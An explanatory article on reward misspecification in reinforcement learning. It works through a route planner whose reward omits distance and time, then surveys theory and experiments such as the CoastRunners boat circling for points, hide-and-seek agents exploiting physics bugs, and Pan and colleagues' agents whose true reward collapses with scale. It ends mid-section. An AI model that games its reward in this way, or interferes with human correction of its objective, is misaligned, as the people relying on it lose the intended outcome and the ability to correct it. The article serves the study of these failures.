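# Reward misspecification in reinforcement learning: the route planner that is not charged for distance or time

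## Reward functions and the route-planning example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, calculated by a rule that people have written or fitted to data. Researchers have used the method to make robots walk and to adjust insulin doses for simulated patients, and developers use it to tune large language models.

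The agent learns to maximise only its reward, so its behaviour depends heavily on the reward function. When that function ranks behaviour differently from how the people concerned would, researchers call it reward misspecification. One cause is omission. For example, a route planner that receives a reward for arriving and a penalty for each traffic jam, but no penalty for distance or time, will take a very long detour to avoid a jam.

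### A car trip as a learning problem

In the route-planning example, an agent chooses the road at every junction as a car crosses a city. At each choice, the state consists of the junction the car has reached, the time, and the traffic on the roads ahead. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, require a state to include everything about the past that affects the future. If traffic jams at 8:30 differ from those at 11:00, the state must include the time.

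A route planner's action is its choice of road. Sutton and Barto point out that one could also model driving at the level of the pedals and steering wheel, or of the torque on the tyres, but a route planner decides only where to go. The agent's environment is everything it cannot change at will, including the streets, the other drivers, the engine and the calculation of the reward.

After each action the car reaches a new state and the agent receives its reward. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing: for each state, it gives the probability of taking each road. An episode is one run of the task, here one trip, and it terminates when the car reaches its destination or when a time limit runs out. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, where T is the number of the last decision:

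G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

Many designers shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 on the twelfth decision adds only 100 × 0.9¹¹, about 31, to the return from the start. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. A car trip ends, so its rewards can be added without discounting (γ = 1). Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, also score drives with an undiscounted sum and describe this as the generally accepted choice for tasks with episodes, though nearly all the papers they reviewed discounted future reward to aid learning.

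Traffic varies, so the same policy yields different returns on different days. Training therefore aims to maximise the expected return, the average over many trips, which ranks all possible policies. This method rests on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Engineers in motion planning and control do the same with the sign reversed, minimising a cost.

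Changing the discount factor, the rule for ending an episode or the length of a step can change which policy ranks highest, even if the reward function stays the same. Knox and colleagues count all three as part of the problem's specification. Of the ten driving papers they studied most closely, one described all three thoroughly, and for the other nine they had to write to the authors.

### The road network

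Three routes lead from the start to the destination. The Direct route runs through the centre, the Ring follows the orbital road, and the Detour goes out through the countryside. The numbers are illustrative. They stay fixed, so each route has a single return that readers can check by hand.

Arrival is worth 100 points to the people in the car and those around them. Each congested stretch costs 10, each minute 0.5 and each kilometre 0.2:

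true return = 100 − 10 × (congested stretches) − 0.5 × (minutes) − 0.2 × (kilometres)

| Route | Distance | Time | Junction decisions | Congested stretches | Charge for time | Charge for distance | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 km | 20 min | 12 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 68 |
| Ring | 25 km | 28 min | 8 | 1 | 14 | 5 | 71 |
| Detour | 60 km | 75 min | 6 | 0 | 37.5 | 12 | 50.5 |

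The Ring has the highest total reward, by a small margin. Compared with the Direct route, it gains 10 points by avoiding one congested stretch but loses 4 more for time and 3 more for distance. The Detour gains another 10 points over the Ring but loses 30.5.

The multipliers in the formula are the weights, and they work as exchange rates. Avoiding one congested stretch is worth 20 extra minutes, or 50 extra kilometres, and no more. (The minutes already include the delay that a jam causes, so the 10 points stand for the rest of the nuisance, such as stop-and-go driving.)

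The true reward does not penalize junction decisions. They matter because a decision lasts 12.5 minutes on average on the Detour and less than two on the Direct route, so a designer who counts decisions is measuring something quite different from time.

### True reward, proxy reward and misspecification

The true reward is the reward function that would express everything the designer and the people affected want. The proxy reward is the function that the agent actually gets. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe the designer's job in these terms. The designer starts from a world model, meaning the task without its rewards, and looks for a proxy that will lead the agent to behaviour with a high true reward. They write the reward for a whole trip as a weighted sum,

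r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where each feature φ measures something about the trip and each w is its weight. If the features are arrival, congested stretches, minutes and kilometres, the true weights in the network are (100, −10, −0.5, −0.2). A designer who thinks only of arrival and traffic hands the agent (100, −10, 0, 0). Time and distance are then omitted terms: they count in the true reward and are absent from the proxy.

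Outside a made-up example, nobody has a list of the true weights. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) observe in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that designers settle for a proxy because it is easier to measure or optimise.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines misspecification as a proxy's failure to preserve the true reward's preference ordering. It defines the proxy gap as the true reward minus the proxy. When the proxy does not charge for time or distance, the gap is −12 on the Direct route, −19 on the Ring and −49.5 on the Detour. An equal gap on all three would do no harm because it would leave their order unchanged, but this gap grows with the length of the route. The proxy still correctly ranks the Ring above the Direct route, but it wrongly ranks the Detour above both.

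Whether a proxy is good enough therefore depends on the roads available. If the Detour is closed, a planner using the faulty proxy picks the right route. A designer who had tested the proxy on only the other two routes would have found nothing wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build their method on this observation. In their example, a designer has grass and dirt paths in mind and never thinks of lava. Rewards with and without a lava penalty produce the same behaviour until the robot meets lava, and then the robot without the penalty drives into it.

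Even a proxy that ranks single trips correctly can still rank policies incorrectly when outcomes are random. Suppose a proxy scores the Ring 4, the Direct route 2 and the Detour 1, which is the correct order. Add a road on which half of all trips turn out like the Ring and half like the Detour. Its average proxy score is 2.5, higher than the Direct route's 2, but its true average is 60.75, lower than the Direct route's 68. An agent that maximises expected return needs a proxy that ranks policies correctly, which depends on the sizes of the differences between trip scores as well as their order.

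### Bad routes with other causes

A car taking the Detour does not prove that its reward was wrong. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a wrong objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. So if a perfect learner with a perfect map would still take the Detour, the reward is at fault.

A planner can also choose the wrong route because its map is wrong. If it has the true reward but a map on which the Detour takes 30 minutes instead of 75, the Detour scores 100 − 15 − 12 = 73, two points more than the Ring. The difference between a wrong map and a wrong reward is easiest to see in a design that *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses as an example, in which one learned model predicts the next state and a separate one scores the predicted path. An engineer could correct the predictions without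 changing how paths are scored.

Poor optimisation is another possibility. An agent that tried the Ring too rarely to learn its value may settle for the Direct route, even if its reward and map are flawless. Published results often make this hard to rule out. Knox and colleagues looked at eight driving papers that used shaping rewards (extra reward meant to speed up learning), and only three reported the agents' return. Without the return, a reader cannot tell how much weak learning and the reward each contributed to the agents' collisions.

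An agent can also learn a different goal from the one its designer rewarded, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward was 10 for getting a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and went past enemies and obstacles to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, but going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, and going right appears to have been easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

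An agent can pursue the wrong goal while remaining capable. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) used an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view vertically, it got stuck in one spot, which was a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent navigated as well as before but followed that partner from one penalty to the next, although it could observe the negative rewards. The equivalent in route planning would be a planner that trained only in cities where the orbital road is best and then took the orbital road everywhere.

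The agent's returns help to distinguish this fault from misspecification. An agent with a misspecified reward scores well on the proxy reward but badly on the true one, whereas an agent that has learned the wrong goal scores badly even on the reward function that trained it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur in one system. In that case, correcting the reward fixes only one of them.

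### Kinds of misspecification

Pan and colleagues sorted the faulty rewards from their experiments, which included simulations of traffic and an epidemic, into three classes: misweighting, ontological and scope. The table describes these classes in plainer words and adds a fourth, omission. The last three road examples come from Pan and colleagues.

| Kind | What is wrong with the proxy | Road example |
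|---|---|---|
| Omitted term | It lacks an outcome that matters | A planner pays nothing for minutes on the road |
| Wrong weight (misweighting) | It has the right outcomes in the wrong proportion | A reward charges too little for acceleration, and so for carbon emissions |
| Stand-in measure (ontological) | It uses a different quantity to capture the same concept | Average vehicle speed replaces average commute time |
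| Too small an area (scope) | It measures the right thing in only some places or at some times | A city monitors speed on highways alone, and congestion moves to local streets |

Pan and colleagues have no category for rewards that omit something relevant. They classify an epidemic reward that ignores the political cost of restrictions as an ontological error. They define such an error as using different measures for the same concept, which fits this case only loosely because the reward contains no measure of political cost.

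These categories overlap, since a scope error is an omission confined to certain places or hours, and an omitted term is mathematically a weight of zero. But a weight of zero behaves differently from one that is too small. Suppose the charges were a tenth of their true values, 0.05 per minute and 0.02 per kilometre. The planner would still take the Detour, which scores 95.05 against the Ring's 88.1, but an uncongested route at the Detour's average speed would lose to the Ring once it took more than about three hours. With both charges at zero, there is no such limit. Amodei and colleagues write that an objective which ignores part of the environment "implicitly expresses indifference" to it, and this is literally true of the omitted minutes and kilometres.

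## What a planner does when distance and time cost nothing

When the reward omits time and distance, whether the planner sends a car into the countryside depends on which terms remain and how many roads it considers. If only arrival earns reward, all routes that arrive score the same. If the reward also penalizes traffic jams, the Detour scores highest, and the planner takes it once its search extends far enough to find it.

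### Only arrival earns reward

Suppose the planner receives 100 for arriving and nothing else, without discounting. The Direct route, the Ring and the Detour then all have a proxy return of 100, and so does any route with loops in it. Say the car can circle a quiet block, 10 kilometres round, in 12 minutes. Each lap lowers the true return by 8 points (6 for time and 2 for distance), so a trip on the Ring with nine laps added has a true return of −1 but still has a proxy return of 100.

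Under this reward, a policy's expected return is 100 times the probability that the car arrives. Every policy that is certain to arrive is therefore optimal, and something other than the reward must determine which one is chosen. A program that compares finished routes may keep the first one on its list. A learning agent may stick with a route it happened to find early, or switch between routes as random errors in its estimates change which one ranks highest. If the choice among the three routes is random, the true return averages about 63, 8 less than the Ring's.

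*Exercises 06*, by Schmidhuber, Graves and colleagues, sets students a problem that also appears in Sutton and Barto's textbook. A designer gives a robot +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, and trains it to maximise total reward. After a while the robot shows no improvement in escaping. This is probably because a robot that wanders for an hour before finding the exit earns the same +1 as one that goes straight there, so once it always gets out eventually, it can't increase its reward by escaping faster.

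With a three-hour time limit, the car can no longer circle all day, but the 20-minute Direct route and the 75-minute Detour still score the same. Discounting breaks this tie, although the discount applies per decision rather than per minute.

### Loops that cost nothing

Loops that add no cost are an old problem in shortest-path theory. In *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis study a traveller who moves between junctions, partly by chance, trying to reach a destination at the lowest expected total cost. They call a policy proper if it reaches the destination with probability one from every starting point, and improper otherwise. Apart from a technical condition on the available actions, their main results assume that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has infinite cost from at least one starting point. If chance plays no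 part, this means that every junction has a path to the destination and that every cycle avoiding the destination has a positive total cost.

When these conditions hold, some proper policy is optimal and the standard planning methods can find it. But if a loop has zero cost, a car can stay in it forever without penalty and never reach the goal, a difficulty that *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) describes. The usual precaution is to give every action some minimum positive cost.

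A reward for arriving helps only if it exceeds the penalties for getting there. Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, give an example with a single junction, where one road leads to the destination and another loops back to the junction without penalty. Circling forever returns 0, so arriving is the only optimal policy if it brings a net gain, and circling forever is optimal if arriving brings a net loss. A planner that penalizes traffic but not time can run into the second case. Suppose it gets 100 for arriving and loses 10 for each congested stretch. If every route to the destination has eleven congested stretches, arriving scores 100 − 110 = −10 and circling a quiet block scores 0, so the car never arrives.

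Free loops can also make a planner's calculations go wrong even when arriving is clearly best. Many planning methods use Bellman's equation, which sets a junction's value to the highest available sum of the next reward and the next junction's value. Suppose a free road joins two junctions, one of which is next to the destination. If arriving earns 100, both junctions are worth 100. But the equation also holds if both are valued at 500, because each junction's 500 follows from the other's. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give a similar example in which the equation has infinitely many solutions. A method that starts with an estimate that is too high and repeatedly applies the equation may never correct it.

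Bertsekas and Yu show that policy iteration, a method that alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it, can switch between a policy that arrives and one that circles. Once the method assigns the junction a value of 100, another lap followed by arrival has the same computed value as arriving now.

One repair is to add a small cost δ to every move. Any positive δ makes the total cost of an improper policy infinite from some starting point, while the cost of a proper policy changes by an amount that shrinks with δ. With δ = 0.01 and a reward only for arriving, the Detour's return drops from 100 to 99.94, and the return from endless circling falls without limit. The car will therefore arrive, but probably by the wrong road, because the Direct route takes twelve decisions to the Detour's six and scores 99.88.

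A later paper, *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2017), assumes only that a path leads from every state to the destination and that no cycle has a negative cost, so it covers maps with zero-cost loops. A cycle with a negative cost gives reward on every lap, so an agent that finds one can increase its return indefinitely by staying in it.

### Traffic costs points and time does not

Now restore the charge of 10 for each congested stretch and keep minutes and kilometres free.

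| Route | Proxy return, arrival only | Proxy return, arrival and traffic | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100 | 80 | 68 |
| Ring | 100 | 90 | 71 |
| Detour | 100 | 100 | 50.5 |

The planner takes the Detour, which scores 10 points higher than the Ring on the proxy but 20.5 points lower on the true reward. The designer added a term that belongs in the reward, with its correct weight, and this made the result worse. Choosing at random among tied routes earned an average true reward of 63, whereas the planner now always takes the Detour, which earns 50.5.

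Lowering the congestion charge to 0.01 per stretch would not change the planner's choice. The routes would score 99.98, 99.99 and 100, with the Detour still highest. Because the proxy does not charge for distance or time, the planner would choose the Detour however long it was. If the road were ten times as long, 600 kilometres and twelve and a half hours, its proxy return would still be 100, but its true return would be −395.

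When distance and time don't affect its reward, a planner leaves the choice among tied routes to chance. This is an example of the indifference Amodei and colleagues describe. They add that an agent whose objective ignores part of its environment might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" in its task. In their example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water in its path, because going around it would slow the robot down. If the detour took no extra time, indifference would leave it to chance whether the robot hit the vase. They also expect side effects to do harm on average, since the existing state of a room or a city may already reflect what people prefer.

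Knox and colleagues recommend that designers look for desired outcomes missing from the reward and add them. They also explain why trading one outcome against another is not a fault in itself. A penalty for fuel use could discourage a car from accelerating even to avoid a crash. But if the reward weights fuel use and crashes correctly, the penalty should have a negligible effect on crashes.

Unlike the Ring, the Detour is not a sensible trade of this kind, but the proxy has no penalty for distance or time that could make the planner avoid it.

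### A wider search finds the worse route

Limiting the planner's search has the same effect as closing roads. In the following table, the charge for traffic stays the same while the search widens step by step.

| Roads considered | Route chosen | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The centre | Direct | 80 | 68 |
| The centre and the orbital road | Ring | 90 | 71 |
| The whole region | Detour | 100 | 50.5 |

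Adding roads can never lower the best available proxy return, because the planner can still make its earlier choice. If the planner had the true reward, the same would hold for the true return. The proxy gives no such guarantee. The first extension of the map raises the true return by 3 points, and the second lowers it by 20.5. A company could therefore buy a faster computer that can search the whole region and get worse trips, even though nobody changed the reward function. Experiments with trained agents have produced the same pattern.

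Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study agents that optimise a fixed proxy that scores outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than one that acts without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward, unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. In their model, simple or random behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from the agent's capability.

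The main theorem's conditions fit route planning badly. It assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so the agent can't infer the value of one outcome from another. An extension lets the agent generalise within groups of outcomes but not between them. On a road trip, though, four weights determine the true return of every route on the map, and a designer who knows them can write a safe reward in one line.

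Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can be useful even with a very uninformative proxy. Their limited agent starts from a baseline policy and is penalised for departing from it, and a parameter λ sets how strongly it pursues the proxy. They show that the agent can beat the baseline for some proxy and some λ, provided that the baseline policies differ in true performance.

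Not every proxy has a useful λ. The proxy that penalises only traffic has none if the baseline is a random choice among the three routes. The limited agent then chooses each route with a probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy return). The true return averages 63.2 at λ = 0 and 60.1 at λ = 0.05, and it keeps falling towards 50.5 as λ grows. Weak optimisation does less damage than strong optimisation, but no amount of it beats picking a route at random. Hiding the countryside from the planner works much better.

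Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, examine how accurate a proxy must be to withstand unlimited optimisation. They consider a world with finitely many states, each of which people value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees only that the agent's values differ from people's in at most a certain share of the states. If people consider no state perfect, one wrong state is enough to permit a proxy that leads to the worst outcome. In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. It values three of the four settings correctly but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide.

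The theorem concerns what could happen, since an error about a state does no harm if the agent still ranks that state low. Which state an error affects can therefore matter more than how many errors there are. A planner that knew the true returns of the Direct route and the Ring but overrated the Detour at 100 would still take the Detour.

### Why the omitted outcome gets worse

The examples so far depend on a map where the clearest road happens to be the longest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a more general reason to expect optimisation to damage whatever the proxy omits.

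The model represents the state of the world as a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L). People's utility U(s) rises strictly with every attribute. Limited resources impose a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises strictly with every attribute. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value bᵢ. A robot receives a proxy for U that rises strictly with some of the attributes and ignores the others. It then changes the world gradually, always respecting the constraint, until the proxy reaches or approaches its highest possible value.

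One example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same eventually happens whichever two of the four attributes the designers reward.

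If the robot's changes settle down to some final state s*, every attribute that the proxy ignores is at its lowest possible value in that state (Theorem 1). The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that one ignored attribute is still above its minimum. Because C rises with every attribute, lowering this one slightly would free some resources, which the robot could use to raise a rewarded attribute slightly. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy value, so the robot could not have settled at s*. The robot lowers the ignored attribute only because that attribute uses resources that could go to a rewarded one.

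As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, this result is unsurprising, and the final state may not even be bad. Perhaps the minimum is quite tolerable. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the harm has no limit:

- For every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, if one pushes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable.
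- At least one ignored attribute can fall low enough. For each u there is a threshold, and the attribute's minimum must lie below it.

Under these conditions, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or lower, for any u, any weights on the rewarded attributes and any optimisation method. The proof extends the earlier one. The set of states with utility of at least u is compact, so one of those states has the highest proxy value. From that state, the robot can again raise the proxy by sacrificing some of an ignored attribute for a rewarded one. A robot that maximises the proxy must therefore leave the set.

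The compactness condition is also necessary. Where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete proxy that a robot can pursue to the limit while utility keeps returning to some fixed level. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it, (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ). In a common case, sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, which makes the set compact under some further assumptions about the form of U and C. Early trades between attributes may be worthwhile, but later ones give up increasing amounts of utility for shrinking gains.

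According to Cross and colleagues, Neth (2026) found the work insightful but objected that it considers only proxies that leave out some attributes entirely. A proxy could depend on every attribute and still be too simple. The objection hardly matters for a missing time or distance penalty, where the only fault is the omitted attribute. But it matters to a designer who hopes a complete list of outcomes will be enough, because Cross and colleagues also find conditions under which a proxy that depends on every attribute leads to catastrophe.

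### How well the theorems fit a road map

The model can be applied to roads by taking freedom from jams, time saved and distance saved as the three attributes. The proxy rewards only the first, so the planner makes the exchange used in the proof of Theorem 1 and gives up savings in time and distance to avoid jams. It chooses the slowest and longest of the three routes, as the theorem would suggest.

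The example only partly matches the proof, which requires a further exchange to be available at every point. The Detour already has zero congested stretches, and no route can have fewer, so no further exchange is possible. An even longer road without traffic would also score 100, so the planner would gain no reward by choosing it over the Detour.

The unlimited harm in Theorem 2 cannot occur on this network either, because a finite map has a longest route that visits no junction twice, and this limits the loss. With only these three routes, the planner can do no worse than 50.5.

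Loops and waiting remove that limit because they can add any number of minutes to a trip. Waiting can also avoid traffic. Suppose the jams on the Direct route clear at 11:00, and the planner, starting at 8:30, parks the car until then. The proxy return rises from 80 to 100 because the planner avoids 20 points in congestion charges. The true return falls from 68 to about 13 because it also counts the wait, which subtracts 75 points, though the drive itself would be a little quicker and recover a few.

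### Holding things fixed and updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider one remedy, forbidding the robot to change any attribute that the proxy ignores. If the proxy values the rewarded attributes as people do, every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility. They acknowledge that this is hard to implement when the ignored attributes are numerous and unknown. The remedy would be useless on the road network, because all three routes differ in both time and distance, so the planner would have no alternatives to compare.

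Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to update the objective over time. A person observes the state at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. This guarantees nothing if the robot may behave arbitrarily between checks, because it could destroy a great deal of an ignored attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one. In the worst case, the best policy is to switch the robot off immediately. They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it gives up an ignored attribute only when doing so increases the proxy reward.

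Under that assumption and some conditions on the shapes of U and C, they prove Theorem 3. If the proxy contains the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivities, then in some region around the current state, any efficient change that raises the proxy also raises utility. The person chooses the attributes again before the robot leaves that region. Repeating this steadily improves utility, provided that the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time between checks and does not interfere with the person's ability to update the proxy. The guaranteed improvement stops when the most sensitive attribute left out of the proxy matters as much as those in it. They show that if the robot can also hold the ignored attributes fixed, a suitable sequence of proxies leads to the best possible state.

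A designer can similarly correct the proxy between car trips. The first trip under the traffic-only proxy takes the Detour and loses 20.5 points compared with the Ring. The designer notices that it took 75 minutes and adds the charge of 0.5 per minute. The routes now score 70, 76 and 62.5, and the planner takes the Ring from then on. Theorem 3 does not rule out that first bad trip, because it covers only small changes and switching from the Ring to the Detour is a large jump. The mistake does little harm because a trip ends after about an hour and the next one starts afresh.

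### Omissions that do no harm

The designer in this example fixed the planner without penalizing distance. Every reward function leaves out almost everything in the world, and most omissions make no difference. For example, a parking fee can be left out if it is the same for every route. An outcome that varies between routes can also be safe to omit if it rises and falls with something the reward already penalizes. The following table leaves out one penalty at a time and keeps the others at their true weights.

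| Omitted charge | Direct | Ring | Detour | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 70 | 76 | 62.5 | Ring |
| Time | 78 | 85 | 88 | Detour |
| Traffic | 88 | 81 | 50.5 | Direct |

Leaving distance out of the reward is harmless because longer routes also take more time, and the time penalty is large enough to rule out the Detour. Leaving out traffic loses only 3 points. Leaving out time sends the car into the countryside, even though the planner is still penalised for distance, which has a correlation of 0.99 with time across the three routes.

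A positive correlation between a proxy and its target therefore does not establish that maximising one maximises the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point and adds that not every proxy becomes harmful, and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the target.

In this case the distance charge favours the right route but is too small to make up for the missing time charge. Raising it to between about 0.29 and 0.67 per kilometre would make the planner pick the Ring. This works only while longer routes are also slower. Suppose a new route includes a ferry and covers 12 kilometres in 90 minutes, with no congestion. At 0.4 per kilometre it scores 95.2 against the Ring's 80, so the planner takes the ferry, for a true return of 52.6.

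## Omitted terms in trained agents: experiments and incidents

Agents that learned by trial and error in games and simulators have failed in the same way as the route planner. Two early cases were accidents, which the designers noticed by watching the agents. Pan and colleagues later wrote faulty rewards on purpose to measure how much true reward an agent loses and whether more capable agents lose more.

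### A boat race and a game of hide-and-seek

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most people take its goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained with the game's score as its reward, which the company had assumed reflected the goal of finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

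The reward had no term for finishing. Circling in the lagoon was a negative-cost cycle, so the agent gained by staying there. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for an intermediate goal can have this effect. In its main example, an agent that stays at an intermediate goal averages a twentieth of the final goal's reward per step. An agent that goes to the final goal earns the full reward but must then spend a very long time elsewhere, so it averages less. A similar fault in a reward meant to speed up learning led a simulated bicycle to ride in circles.

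In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders got +1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. The reward had no term for staying in the arena, and without one, hiders "in rare cases" learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly, according to a summary by Packt Hub. Pan and colleagues mention the case without the word "rare", but the rarity matters because an agent still has to find the bad behaviour that an omission makes rewarding.

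The researchers added a penalty of 10 for agents that went too far outside an 18-metre square, enough to cancel ten steps of successful hiding. The penalty did not apply to objects. Seekers used ramps to climb into the hiders' shelters, and hiders also learned to exploit the contact physics to remove the ramps from the play area.

Some exploits appeared only after very long training. After 380 million episodes, the seekers began climbing onto boxes and riding them to the shelter, because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it was off the ground. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes in place before building their shelter. Baker and colleagues had expected the contest to end two stages earlier, once the hiders had learned to keep the ramps away from the seekers.

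### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues used four simulated tasks. In the traffic task, the agent sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars, while the other cars follow a standard model of human driving. In the epidemic task, it raises, lowers or maintains the level of social restrictions each day in a population modelled on Austin, Texas, and it sees test results but not the true number of infections. In the insulin task, it doses a patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes. The fourth task is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies.

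For these tasks they wrote nine proxies, each with a known flaw. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Charges too little for acceleration | No | No |
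| Traffic | Charges too little for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average velocity in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures velocity only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Charges too little for harm to health | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Charges too little for jerky movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival and penalises shooting, in place of the game score | No | No |
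| Insulin | Uses health risk in place of the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

Larger networks did worse on the true reward in five of the nine cases. In four of these, the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively at some network size and its true reward dropped sharply, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. The drop was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

### The merging car, the epidemic and the insulin pump

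The clearest phase transition occurred in a driving task on a highway with an on-ramp. The true reward counted commute time, but the proxy used the average velocity of all the cars instead. Agents with small networks merged onto the highway and slowed traffic slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

An example with invented numbers shows how stopping on the ramp can raise the proxy, average speed. Suppose nineteen cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all twenty drive at 22 metres per second. If it stops, the other nineteen drive at 25 and the average is 23.75, but the stopped car's commute gets longer for as long as the simulation runs.

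Average velocity can also be a good substitute for time. In the road network, the Direct route averages 30 kilometres per hour, the Detour 48 and the Ring about 54, so a planner rewarded only for speed would correctly choose the Ring. It would choose wrongly if someone built a road with a higher average speed that was long enough to take more time.

In the epidemic task, the proxy counted infections and restrictions, as measures of health and the economy, but left out political consequences. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones and so kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. Their policy was better on everything the proxy measured. Pan and colleagues score it as worse because strict rules may provoke unrest when few infections are visible. The size of the difference depends on the weight they gave to politics, and some readers might prefer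 the larger networks' policy.

The insulin controller minimised a measure of the patient's health risk that did not include cost. The true reward was for minimising the expected cost to a patient who could not afford the safest treatment, at 1,350 dollars per emergency visit and 0.32 dollars per unit of insulin. Larger networks lowered the risk but gave more insulin, which raised the total cost. An emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger networks must have used more than that for each visit they prevented.

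### Flaws that did no harm

Four of the proxies caused no loss as networks grew. In the Riverraid version that penalised shooting, larger networks steered better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so the proxy and the game score rose together. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game ran on, which earned them a high proxy reward for staying alive without shooting.

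The other Riverraid flaw was harmless when capability was measured by network size, but when the researchers trained an agent for longer, its true reward rose at first and then fell. They tried two further measures of capability on other tasks. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. Testing more of the population, which gave the epidemic agent better information, lowered the true reward slightly.

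### Correlation and the detectors

True reward can fall even when the proxy is strongly correlated with it. Pan and colleagues ran agents thirty times at each of two points, early in training and at their highest proxy reward. In most cases the two rewards were positively correlated. The correlation was weaker late in training but still high, yet agents lost true reward. The exception was the highway merge with average velocity as the proxy, where the correlation was negative.

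In a real city or hospital, nobody may be able to observe the true reward while the agent is at work. The researchers therefore tested whether a program could detect a bad agent by comparing it with a trusted one, a small or medium-sized network that people had checked. At regular points in a run, the detector compares the probabilities the two agents give to each action and combines the differences into one score. The test set had 74 agents from five versions of the traffic and epidemic tasks. One researcher labelled the agents acceptable or problematic and left out the doubtful ones.

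The detectors were judged by the chance that they give a problematic agent a higher score than an acceptable one, so guessing would get 50%. A detector based on the average difference got 88.9% on the highway bottleneck but 45.2% on the epidemic. Another, based on the range of the differences and using a different distance measure, got 88.1% on the epidemic but 57.1% on the merge with velocity measured in one place. Each of the three reported detectors fell below 60% on at least one task. These percentages are rough, because each task had only 10 to 23 agents. Comparing agents with a trusted policy also has a problem in principle, because an agent that has found a better policy will also act differently from the trusted one.

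### Do more capable agents lose more?

Later work has confirmed that these proxies produce bad agents. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reran three of the tasks and compared the trained agents with a base policy meant to represent ordinary behaviour, such as a standard model of human driving. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

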